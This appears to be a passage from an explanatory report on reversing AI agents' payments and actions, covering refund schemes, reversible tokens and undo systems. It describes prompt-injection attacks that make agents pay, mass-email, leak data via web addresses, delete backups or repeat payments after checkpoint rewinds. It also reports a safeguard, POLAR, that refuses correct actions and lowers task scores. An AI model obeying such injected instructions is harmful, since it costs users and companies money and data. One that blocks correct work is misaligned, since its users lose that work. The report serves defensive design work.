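The merchant's bank can protect itself by keeping some of his receipts in reserve. Circle's *Refund Protocol* (2025), a smart contract from the company that issues USDC, allows a similar reserve. It holds each payment for a fixed period, during which an arbiter can order a refund. The arbiter can also let the seller withdraw money early, keeping back only 5% of receipts in Circle's example.

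A 5% reserve may be enough for an honest shop with a few returns. But if a fake shop takes $100,000, withdraws $95,000 and delivers nothing, the reserve returns only $5,000 to its customers. New sellers would therefore need much larger reserves until they had built up a record.

### Following the money across banks

A Pix payment is final within seconds, but since 2021 Brazilian banks have had a procedure for getting stolen money back. The victim can complain up to 80 days after the payment. Her bank must open a case at once, without first judging the complaint or asking for documents, and should do so within 30 minutes in 95% of cases. The recipient's bank immediately freezes whatever is left in the account, up to the stolen amount.

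The recipient's bank then has seven days to decide whether its customer committed fraud. If it finds fraud, the victim's bank has another 72 hours to ask for the money, and the recipient's bank should normally return it within six hours.

The procedure recovered an average of only 9.3% of the contested value in 2025, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Aprimoramentos no Mecanismo Especial de Devolução* (2025), a presentation to banks. The figure excludes unreported thefts, so it is roughly q in the window model, and extending the 80-day limit would hardly change it. The central bank said recovery was low because banks could freeze only the first account to receive the money, while thieves quickly spread it across others.

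A new version of the procedure can trace stolen money beyond the first account that receives it. Banco Central do Brasil (2026) made this version compulsory in February 2026 and scheduled the further tracing for May 11. In the presentation's example, a thief takes 1,000 reais and moves the money through several mules. The thief's own account is empty, but the mules' accounts yield 200 reais, nothing, and 50 reais. The last account has 800 reais frozen in it, and the victim receives the 750 she is still owed.

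This example shows a complete recovery, but real ones will often fall short. If a mule withdraws the cash before his bank freezes the account, tracing shows where the money went but doesn't bring it back.

The guide also protects honest recipients. If the thief spends the stolen money on a phone at an ordinary shop, the shop keeps the payment. The payer has to show that the seller committed the fraud, whereas with a card chargeback it's enough to say she doesn't recognise the purchase. The procedure doesn't cover payments sent to the wrong person by mistake, so it wouldn't help a user whose agent had misread an account number.

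### Reversible tokens

Wang and colleagues proposed a similar procedure for Ethereum, a blockchain on which many digital tokens run. Each transfer of their tokens would remain reversible for a short period, perhaps four days. To get stolen tokens back, the victim submits evidence and a deposit. A panel of judges takes a day or two to decide whether to freeze the tokens. A trial follows, which may last weeks or months. The judges then either return the tokens to the victim or release them.

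The contract will freeze tokens only if the disputed transfer is still within the four-day window, so the time judges take to decide uses up part of it. If they take two days, the victim has only two days to notice the theft. In the window model, that delay lowers the share recovered from 98% to 86% when victims take a day to notice on average, and from 44% to 25% when they take a week.

The thief may have passed the tokens on by then. Suppose he steals 100 tokens and sends 25 to each of two other accounts. The contract freezes the 50 he still has and the 25 in each of the other accounts. It finds and freezes the tokens in a single transaction, so he can't move them during the search.

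The right response is less clear when somebody has mixed stolen tokens with legitimate ones. For example, an account holding ten legitimate tokens might receive ten stolen ones, then pay ten to a plumber and later ten to an electrician. The contract would freeze the electrician's ten, not the plumber's, because it starts with the most recent payment. Wang and colleagues say that there is no correct answer in such a case. They show that splitting the freeze evenly, which might seem fairer, would freeze too little to repay the victim in some networks of payments.

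Under the Stanford rule, an honest electrician could lose payment for work she has already done, and someone who unknowingly buys a stolen digital collectible would have to give it up. The rule therefore makes honest sellers worry about where their customers' money came from. Pix instead lets an honest seller keep the money, so a thief can put stolen money out of reach by buying something from one.

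### Data that the buyer has already used

None of these methods suits most of what agents buy through x402. An agent that pays a cent for a weather forecast reads it a moment later, and the seller can't take it back. If the agent bought computing time, the seller has already used the electricity. A refund would move the loss from the buyer to the seller.

Giving refunds on request would also reward dishonest buyers. Suppose agents buy data in a million one-cent purchases, and 0.1% of the data is worthless. Buyers lose $10 in total. If sellers gave refunds on request and buyers falsely claimed them on 2% of purchases, sellers would lose $200.

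Having a person examine each claim would cost more than the claim is worth. If an employee paid $20 an hour spent three minutes on a dispute, that would cost a dollar, the price of a hundred forecasts. Automatic systems can be expensive too. Circle notes that its contract handles payments one at a time, so withdrawing a given sum costs about ten times as much if it came from 100 payments rather than ten.

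phdargen, a developer who reviewed the authCapture specification, pointed out that x402's ordinary payments already protect buyers when a server fails to respond, because no payment goes through. What remains is mostly buyers who are unhappy with what they got, and it is hard for anyone else to say whether they are right. Mohammadkhani and colleagues likewise think instant, final payment is the right design for data and computing, and want escrow for things like flights and repairs.

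Even without refunds, buyers can limit their losses. An agent that needs $100 of computing could pay a dollar at a time and check each result before paying for the next. A seller who cheated it would make one dollar. x402 also has an extension for signed offers and receipts, which a disappointed buyer could use to warn others about a seller.

### Spending caps

A spending cap limits V, the value a thief can take, and leaves the recovery rate r unchanged. It works even if the user never notices the theft, and nobody has to judge a dispute. But whatever the thief does take is gone, and the cap stops the agent from making larger purchases the user would have wanted.

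A daily spending cap protects a user much less if she is slow to notice theft. Suppose an agent can spend $50 a day, and a criminal takes the full amount every afternoon. If the user finds out on the seventh evening, the criminal has $350. If she can recall payments for 72 hours, she gets back the last three, worth $150, and he keeps $200. A weekly cap of $100 would have protected her better, even without recall.

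Caps and recall windows therefore suit different payments. For purchases of a few cents, a low cap takes little effort to run and rarely blocks one. A $50 cap would block a $600 flight, so a large purchase needs another protection, such as escrow.

### Waiting for the money

Sellers dislike reversible payments partly because they have to wait for their money. If a shop sells $10,000 of goods a day and can't use the money for four days, it always has $40,000 tied up. Borrowing that amount at 10% would cost $4,000 a year, or about 0.1% of its sales. With a 60-day wait, the cost would be 1.6%. A profitable shop could easily manage a four-day wait, but a new one might not be able to pay its suppliers.

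The wait also affects what people can do with the money. Wang and colleagues expect exchanges to refuse recently transferred reversible tokens, or to delay the trade until nobody can take them back. Two reversible tokens can be swapped for each other immediately, since the exchange can reverse its own side if it loses the other. Wang and colleagues call reversibility "viral" because this would encourage people to make other tokens reversible too.

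A recipient who doesn't want to wait for a payment to become final could pay someone else to take the risk of a reversal. *R-Pool and Settlement Markets for Recoverable ERC-20R Tokens* (Wang, Wang et al., 2023) describes a pool that exchanges recent, reversible tokens for final ones at a discount. Several assessors estimate the chance that a victim will reclaim the tokens, and the pool uses the median of their rates. An assessor who estimates a 40% chance would offer 0.6 final tokens for each reversible one. The assessors must keep their own money in the pool, which gives them a reason to be careful.

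The pool also pays less when it is running short of final tokens:

rate = R × min(1, (s/v) / κ)

R is the assessors' rate, s/v is the share of the pool's tokens that are final, and κ is the share below which the price of reversible tokens starts to fall. If R is 0.98, κ is 40% and only 30% of the tokens are final, a user gets 73.5 final tokens for 100 reversible ones. Most people would rather wait a day than pay that much. By then many of the pool's reversible tokens would have become final, and the price would have recovered.

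A thief would want to use such a pool, because he would lose everything he stole if he waited for the victim to complain. He might get a good rating for an empty account, then steal the tokens and use the old rating to sell them. The design prevents this by cancelling the rating whenever tokens enter or leave the account.

### False claims and self-theft

Anyone who can reverse a payment can use that power to cheat. One early proposal for a reversible token let the sender recall a payment within 30 days. As Wang and colleagues point out, a customer could hire someone, wait for the work to be finished, and take the money back on day 28. Later designs therefore require evidence to reverse a payment.

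A deposit also discourages false claims. Suppose a false claim for $100 has a 20% chance of success, and the claimant loses his deposit if he fails. With a deposit of $25, his expected gain and expected loss are both $20, so he has no reason to try. An honest victim who expects the judges to believe her 80% of the time would still claim, but if the thief has emptied her wallet, she may not have $25 for the deposit.

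It is difficult to measure how common false claims are, because a successful one looks just like an honest complaint.

Florêncio and Herley describe a dishonest bank customer who secretly pays himself and then claims a refund. His claim would be easier to support if he used an agent. He could hide an instruction on a web page he controls and send his agent there. The agent would pay $1,000 to his second wallet, and its logs would record a genuine prompt injection.

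If his bank refunds him from its own money, he ends up with $2,000, but if he can only get back what somebody freezes in the second wallet, he ends up with the $1,000 he started with. Recovery is therefore much safer than reimbursement in this respect.

That safety disappears if the second wallet can get final money early. Under Circle's protocol, one person secretly acting as both buyer and seller could make a payment, withdraw it early and then claim that the goods never arrived. If the arbiter accepted the claim and chose to cover the refund itself, the seller would owe it money and have no intention of repaying.

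The same trick might work on the pool for reversible tokens. A user sends 1,000 tokens to her second account, sells them to the pool for 980 final tokens and reports a theft. If the judges believe her, she gets the 1,000 back from the pool and has nearly doubled her money. The assessors would have to spot the fraud before anyone complained.

### Who decides

Anyone who can reverse payments has power over other people's money. An arbiter who could send escrowed money anywhere could steal it, so Circle's contract only lets the arbiter pay the seller or refund an address the buyer chose in advance. The arbiter can still cheat within those limits. In Circle's example, an arbiter secretly buys a pair of boots, receives them in perfect condition and approves his own refund.

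Even a refund made in good faith can be lost. In separate instructions for businesses, Circle warns that refunds in digital currency are themselves irreversible. Many exchanges send customers' payments from a shared wallet, and a refund to that wallet may never reach the right customer.

Wang and colleagues propose a panel of judges, perhaps 12, drawn at random from a large pool. The judges would get the same pay however they voted, and their names would stay secret until after the vote so nobody would know whom to bribe. Wang and colleagues admit that this would make bribery harder but not impossible.

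Brazil leaves the decision to the banks. Customers can't opt out, because the contract for every personal account must let the bank freeze and return money without asking. The recipient's bank also has a reason to accept complaints, because it may have to repay the victim itself if it rejects one and the payment turns out to have been fraudulent, whereas it owes nothing if it accepts one and the account is empty. A recipient who thinks his bank was wrong can contest the return, but he has to allege that the payer committed fraud.

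The developers of authCapture disagreed about this too. phdargen wanted the facilitator to control refunds, so that an agent would know from the start whom to ask. A1igator objected that x402 was meant to avoid trusting facilitators that much, and wanted buyers and sellers to be able to choose their own arbiters. The specification leaves the choice open, which is more flexible, but an agent may then have to judge whether an arbiter it has never heard of is honest, and a criminal seller could propose a friend as the arbiter.

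### Anderson's proposals and Oliver's reply

In 2007 Anderson proposed that payments should be revocable by default. People could still buy irrevocable ones, but a company that sold an irrevocable instrument, including cash, in exchange for stolen money would be liable for at least 90 days. He expected criminals to control many accounts at any time, and wanted payment systems that could cope with this instead of relying on keeping them out. Designers of AI agents face much the same problem if they can't reliably prevent prompt injection.

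He gave the example of buying a car, when he paid his bank £40 for a bank draft to assure the dealer that the payment wouldn't bounce. The fee was for taking on the risk. If the car cost £10,000, the fee would cover the bank as long as fewer than one such draft in 250 resulted in a total loss.

E-gold's exchangers already risked a loss when a buyer paid with a stolen credit card. Anderson's rule would have exposed them to a similar risk when a thief paid with money from a hacked bank account. They would have had to charge more, wait longer before transferring the e-gold, or find out more about their customers. The same would apply to a company that sells digital currency to people's agents.

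Charging everyone more may not work. Suppose 1% of an exchanger's sales are to thieves, so it adds a 1% fee. The thieves don't mind, because they are spending someone else's money. If half the honest customers leave, nearly 2% of the remaining sales are to thieves, and the fee has to rise again. A fixed fee like the one for Anderson's draft can last only if the seller can keep most thieves away.

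Anderson had complained that checking identity documents cost banks a great deal and did nothing to recover stolen money. Oliver replied that there was still much to gain from better identification, since American banks were only just introducing two-factor logins on a large scale. He also expected a new rule to make companies identify themselves fully in every direct debit, so that customers and banks could trace them. Banks that kept submitting improper debits would face rising fines and could eventually lose the right to submit any.

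His other point was that banks need finality to manage their risk. They can lose money whenever a customer withdraws a deposit that somebody can still reclaim. Florêncio and Herley cite a 2007 report to Congress that put banks' recoveries on fraudulent cheques at 30%, and think banks probably recover about the same share from mules. If every payment stayed revocable for 90 days, banks would have to hold customers' money or accept more of these losses.

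The two proposals are more compatible than the argument makes them seem. A company that is liable for stolen money has good reason to identify its customers, and can then safely give the ones it knows final payment sooner. A wallet provider could make an agent's payment to a supplier of ten years final immediately, but hold a payment of the same size to a shop that opened last week.

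## Undoing changes to files, databases and messages

Suppose a broadband company asks its agent to cut the monthly price from £30 to £27 for 200 long-standing customers and email them about it. The agent misreads the request, or follows an instruction hidden in a customer's message, and cuts the price for all 2,000 customers, then emails them all.

The company hasn't paid anybody, so escrow and chargebacks can't help. It has to correct 1,800 prices and deal with 1,800 emails that promise a discount it never meant to give.

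### Four ways to undo the discount

A snapshot is a copy of the database that the company's software saves before the agent changes anything. Restoring it puts every price back to £30, including those of the 200 customers who should have had the discount, so the agent has to apply their discount again. If the company has already sent bills at £27, restoring the database doesn't collect the missing £3.

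With a staged change, the agent edits a separate copy of the prices, and the real prices change only when a person or program commits the edits. A very simple program could block the commit if the agent had changed 2,000 prices instead of 200.

A compensating action makes up for the mistake afterwards. The company could raise the 1,800 prices again and send an apology. Letting those customers keep the discount for one month to avoid complaints would cost £5,400.

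A held outbox keeps each email for a while, perhaps 30 minutes, before sending it. Until then, the company can delete it.

| Technique | Wrong prices | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Restores the old prices, but may erase later changes | No effect |
| Staged change | Stops them before they take effect | No effect, unless the emails wait for the same approval |
| Compensating action | Corrects them afterwards | Adds a correction, but customers may have read the original |
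| Held outbox | No effect | Cancels any that haven't gone out |

Staging and a held outbox work well together if the emails go out only after the new prices have taken effect. Otherwise, the company might reject the price change and still send the emails announcing it.

In the window model for recalling payments, a 30-minute hold catches only about 2% of mistakes if people take a day on average to notice them. A short hold is much more useful if something prompts a person to look, such as an alert when the agent messages more than 500 people at once.

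### Saving a copy first

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a system that takes snapshots automatically. It divides an agent into two separate programs. One runs the language model and can only propose actions. The other checks each proposal and carries out the ones it accepts. Before overwriting or deleting a file or changing a configuration, this second program saves the old contents so that the user can later order a rollback.

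The general design also covers database writes, although Fokou's description of the working version mentions only files and configurations. By default, the system keeps at most 100 snapshots, each for up to 30 days. If it discards the oldest first, an attacker might get the agent to make 100 trivial edits after a harmful one, which would remove the snapshot needed to undo the harmful edit.

Fokou tested the checks by feeding them 280 harmful actions directly, as if an attacker had complete control of the language model. The checks blocked 277 of them and, in a separate test, allowed all 50 legitimate actions. A stricter setting blocked all 280 harmful actions but also 18 of the 50 legitimate ones. These are good results for prevention, but they don't measure whether the snapshots can restore anything.

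Fokou acknowledges that the system can't reverse sent emails, published messages or requests to other companies' services. It also doesn't inspect the contents of scripts that the agent writes and runs, so a script could presumably delete files without triggering a snapshot.

### Running the steps backwards

In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long database task into small steps, each paired with a compensating action that reverses its effects. They called this a saga. If a saga has steps T₁, T₂ and T₃, and T₃ fails, the system runs C₂ and then C₁, the compensating actions for T₂ and T₁.

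*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this to groups of AI agents. In its example, agents book a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, another hotel and a flight home. If the train is unavailable, the system can cancel the Berlin hotel and then the flight, paying any cancellation fees. It also records which bookings depend on which others, so it can replan only the affected part of the trip.

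SagaLLM keeps these records outside the language model because models can lose track of what they have already done. In one test, a traffic accident at 1 p.m. forced DeepSeek R1 to revise a plan for getting guests to a wedding. The new plan had a driver leaving for the airport just after 1 p.m., although he had already arrived there at 12:40. A model that makes this kind of mistake can't be relied on to keep track of which bookings to cancel.

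Chang and Geng's evidence comes from case studies on four planning problems, using models from early 2025. They don't report how often compensation succeeded, and nobody was attacking the agents in these case studies.

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that undo can help. It describes a system of agents that repair faults in cloud computing services. Before each attempted repair, the system records the state of the service. It then runs up to 20 commands and calculates a severity score from the number of alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. If the score is no higher than before, the system keeps the changes. Otherwise, an undo agent reverses them, starting with the most recent.

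For example, an attempt to install faulty software might raise the score from 15 to 30, and the undo agent would bring it back to 15. To make this possible, STRATUS rejects commands it can't reverse or replaces them with ones it can. It moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

Using GPT-4o, STRATUS solved nine of 13 repair problems. A version that could retry but couldn't undo its failed attempts solved three, and a version with only one attempt solved two. The test was small and the model is old, but the difference is large, plausibly because without undo each new attempt also had to deal with the changes left by earlier failures. However, the full system took an average of 812 seconds per problem, compared with 73 seconds for the single-attempt version.

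Chen, Pan and colleagues also prove that a completed repair attempt never leaves the severity score above its starting level. They assume that undo restores the earlier state exactly and that only one agent makes changes at a time. The proof covers only what the score measures. Undercharging customers by £3 doesn't trigger any technical alerts, so STRATUS would have kept the broadband company's mistaken discount.

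### Refusing actions that have no undo

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, check for a way back before the agent acts. Somebody who knows the agent's tools first writes a table of which actions can reverse which others. When the agent proposes a change, POLAR looks for a sequence of actions that would undo it and gives each step a score:

- An exact inverse scores w, a number up to 1 that reflects the table author's confidence in it.
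- An inverse that works only under some condition scores w if the condition holds, and 0 otherwise.
- A compensation scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss stands for something like a cancellation fee.
- A step that uses something up for good, or has an effect outside the system, scores 0.

The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR refuses the change if that score is below 0.80. Suppose the price cut has an exact inverse with a score of 0.95, but the email scores 0 because it goes to outsiders. If the agent proposes both together, the sequence scores 0 and POLAR refuses it. POLAR would refuse even if the agent had picked the right 200 customers, because the score doesn't reflect whether the user wanted the action.

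Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a phone company. POLAR improved the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. On the airline tasks, four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18, but the score of the model that had done best without POLAR fell from 0.66 to 0.54. One model's score on the shop tasks fell from 0.46 to 0.21.

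POLAR may help a weak agent because many of the changes it proposes are wrong, while a better agent loses the ability to make correct ones. Kang and colleagues say that they haven't established this explanation, and that the scores don't measure how much harm POLAR prevented. POLAR's table could also be wrong about what is reversible.

### Asking before acting

Asking the user for approval is less drastic than refusing. Waghmare and Sufi used 2,158 recorded runs of agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to study how often their reversibility classes would lead to such a request. They compared their approval rule with a simpler one that pauses the agent whenever it tries to change something.

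An attacker succeeded in 47 of the runs, and in 29 of these Waghmare and Sufi could link the success to a particular action. Their rule would have paused all 29 actions, while the simple rule would have paused 18. In 1,209 runs without an attack, the two rules would have paused almost equally often, 1,904 and 1,895 times.

All 11 additional actions came from tests on a simulated version of the workplace chat service Slack, and the five-class rule caught them only because it treats retrieving a web page as a possible leak. When Waghmare and Sufi counted retrieval as ordinary reading, their rule caught the same number of actions as the simple one. So the replay supports watching for leaks through web addresses, but it doesn't show that sorting the other actions into five classes catches more attacks.

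The rule also didn't stop any live attack. It only identified where an agent would have asked for approval, and the user might have said yes. The agent would have paused at least once in 651 of the 770 harmless runs in which it completed its task, so users might soon approve requests without reading them.

Snapshots can reduce the number of pauses, because an agent needs less supervision when someone can restore what it changes. Waghmare and Sufi simulated this for 15 additions to private files, and the saved copies restored all 15 files exactly. Of the 15 pauses this removed, 14 were in runs with an attack and only one in a harmless run. The rule would still have paused the 29 actions linked to successful attacks. But a saved copy protects only the file, whereas a pause might also have alerted the user to the attack.

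### Later work and unfinished merges

When other people have edited a file since the agent did, a three-way merge can remove the agent's changes and keep theirs. It compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, this worked on all four files when a colleague had later edited a different paragraph. When the colleague had edited the same line as the agent, the software left the file alone so that a person could decide.

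A similar method can work for databases. The broadband company could keep a list of the prices the agent changed and restore each one to £30 only if it is still £27. If a colleague has since moved a customer to a £20 plan, that price stays at £20. Waghmare and Sufi found that such conditional updates restored the right values and left later changes in place.

The database's rollback command didn't work because the agent's tool had already committed the change when it returned its result. Staging has to start before the edit, with a tool that waits for approval before committing.

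Even a documented undo command may not restore everything. Git, a program for tracking versions of code, records each set of changes as a "commit". It can also merge two people's work, and while a merge is unfinished it keeps markers showing which versions it is combining. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's tool make a commit in the middle of a merge, then used the recommended command to undo it. This restored the files but not the markers. Someone who then finished the merge could record it as an ordinary commit, with no sign that it had combined two versions.

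Undoing "the latest commit" also went wrong when a colleague had committed after the agent. The command removed the colleague's commit from the branch's history and left the agent's in place. A simple check that the latest commit was still the agent's prevented this.

Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to look for problems, so the results don't show how often undo fails in practice. They also made the changes one after another, but in real use a colleague might edit a file while the agent is restoring it.

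### When an agent forgets what it has done

Many agent programs let people rewind an agent to a checkpoint, a saved copy of its working memory. This restores what the agent knew at the time, but doesn't reverse what it has since done elsewhere. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *ACRFence* how a criminal could exploit this mismatch.

In one example, a user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a reference number and pays. It then contacts a service that Bob controls to confirm the receipt, and the service sends a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The agent's software automatically restores it to a checkpoint from before the payment. The agent now has no record of the payment, so it pays again with a new reference number. The bank treats this as a separate payment, and Bob gets $1,000.

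Zheng and colleagues tested this with a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all ten trials where they restored it and in none of the ten where they didn't. The recovery feature would let Bob repeat the trick and steal another $500 after each crash.

A rewound agent can also reuse an approval. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent carries it out. A dishonest employee then rewinds the agent to just after the approval and tells it to delete another customer's data. This attack worked both times when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but failed every time when the server kept a list of used approvals.

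Such accidents seem common. Zheng and colleagues found reports of repeated or leftover actions in all 12 agent programs they surveyed, including one that sent duplicate emails. If the broadband company's agent crashed halfway through its mailing, a restored version might write to the first 1,000 customers twice.

An agent can repeat an action even without a rewind. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a server carries out a request but its confirmation gets lost. Agents running on two small open models completed 83.5% of tasks when nothing went wrong. When those successful trials were rerun with a lost confirmation, the agents recovered in only 46.7% of them. Simply retrying the request produced duplicate effects in 53.3% of all trials that used this method.

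The usual way to prevent duplicates is an idempotency key, a reference number that stays the same when a program repeats a request, so that the server can recognise the repeat and ignore it. These keys eliminated duplicates in the three services that supported them. But six of the 12 services had no way of recognising a repeat, and the overall rate of duplicates fell only to 45.4%.

Bob's trick worked even though the bank checked for repeated reference numbers, because the agent made up a new one. Sah and colleagues instead had ordinary software calculate each reference number from the task and the contents of the request, so an identical payment would get the same number. This is safer than relying on the model's memory, but it could still fail for the discount emails. If the restored agent worded them differently, they would get different numbers.

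Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the agent. If a restored agent tries to repeat a payment, the system would return the original result without paying again. If the agent tries something different, the system would block it until someone explicitly approved the new action. A language model would decide whether two requests meant the same thing, and an attacker might be able to fool the model. Zheng and colleagues had not yet built the system. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) develops the idea into a formal specification, checks five agent frameworks against it and provides a fix for the software that saves checkpoints.

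### Which attackers lose money

Backups do the most to reduce the profit from extortion by deletion. In an earlier example, a backup cut the cost of replacing a deleted database from $50,000 to $500. If the attacker has kept a copy to sell back to the company, the most the company has reason to pay for it falls by the same amount.

This works only if the attacker can't delete the backup too. If there is a one in five chance that he can, the most he can expect to get rises from $500 to about $10,400. Backups should be somewhere the agent can't change, as they are in Fokou's design. STRATUS moves deleted files to a backup volume, which protects against mistakes, but if the agent has permission to empty that volume, an attacker could tell it to.

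An attacker can also make small changes and wait. If a company keeps backups for 30 days and takes 40 days to notice that somebody has been corrupting its records, every backup may contain some of the damage.

Restoring a database does not stop an attacker who has copied it from threatening to publish it. Every snapshot of customer data is also another copy that could be stolen. A held outbox could stop the agent from emailing the data to a stranger, but the agent could still leak it in the address of a web page it requests, unless web requests were held too. Holding them would make the agent very slow at any task that involves browsing.

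Some thieves alter data so that somebody will pay them later. For example, an attacker might get an agent to replace a supplier's bank account number with his own. He gains nothing until the company next pays the supplier. If the accounts department rejects the change while it is staged for approval, or restores the old number before the payment goes out, he gets no money. Once the payment has gone out, the company has to recover it, which is usually much harder than correcting a database.

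Holding an agent's emails before they are sent can also stop an attacker from using it to send a scam. If he got the broadband company's agent to email all 2,000 customers a link to a fake billing page, and 1% of them paid £27, he would make £540. If the company deleted the emails while they were held, he would make nothing. A correction sent the next morning would help only the customers who hadn't paid yet.
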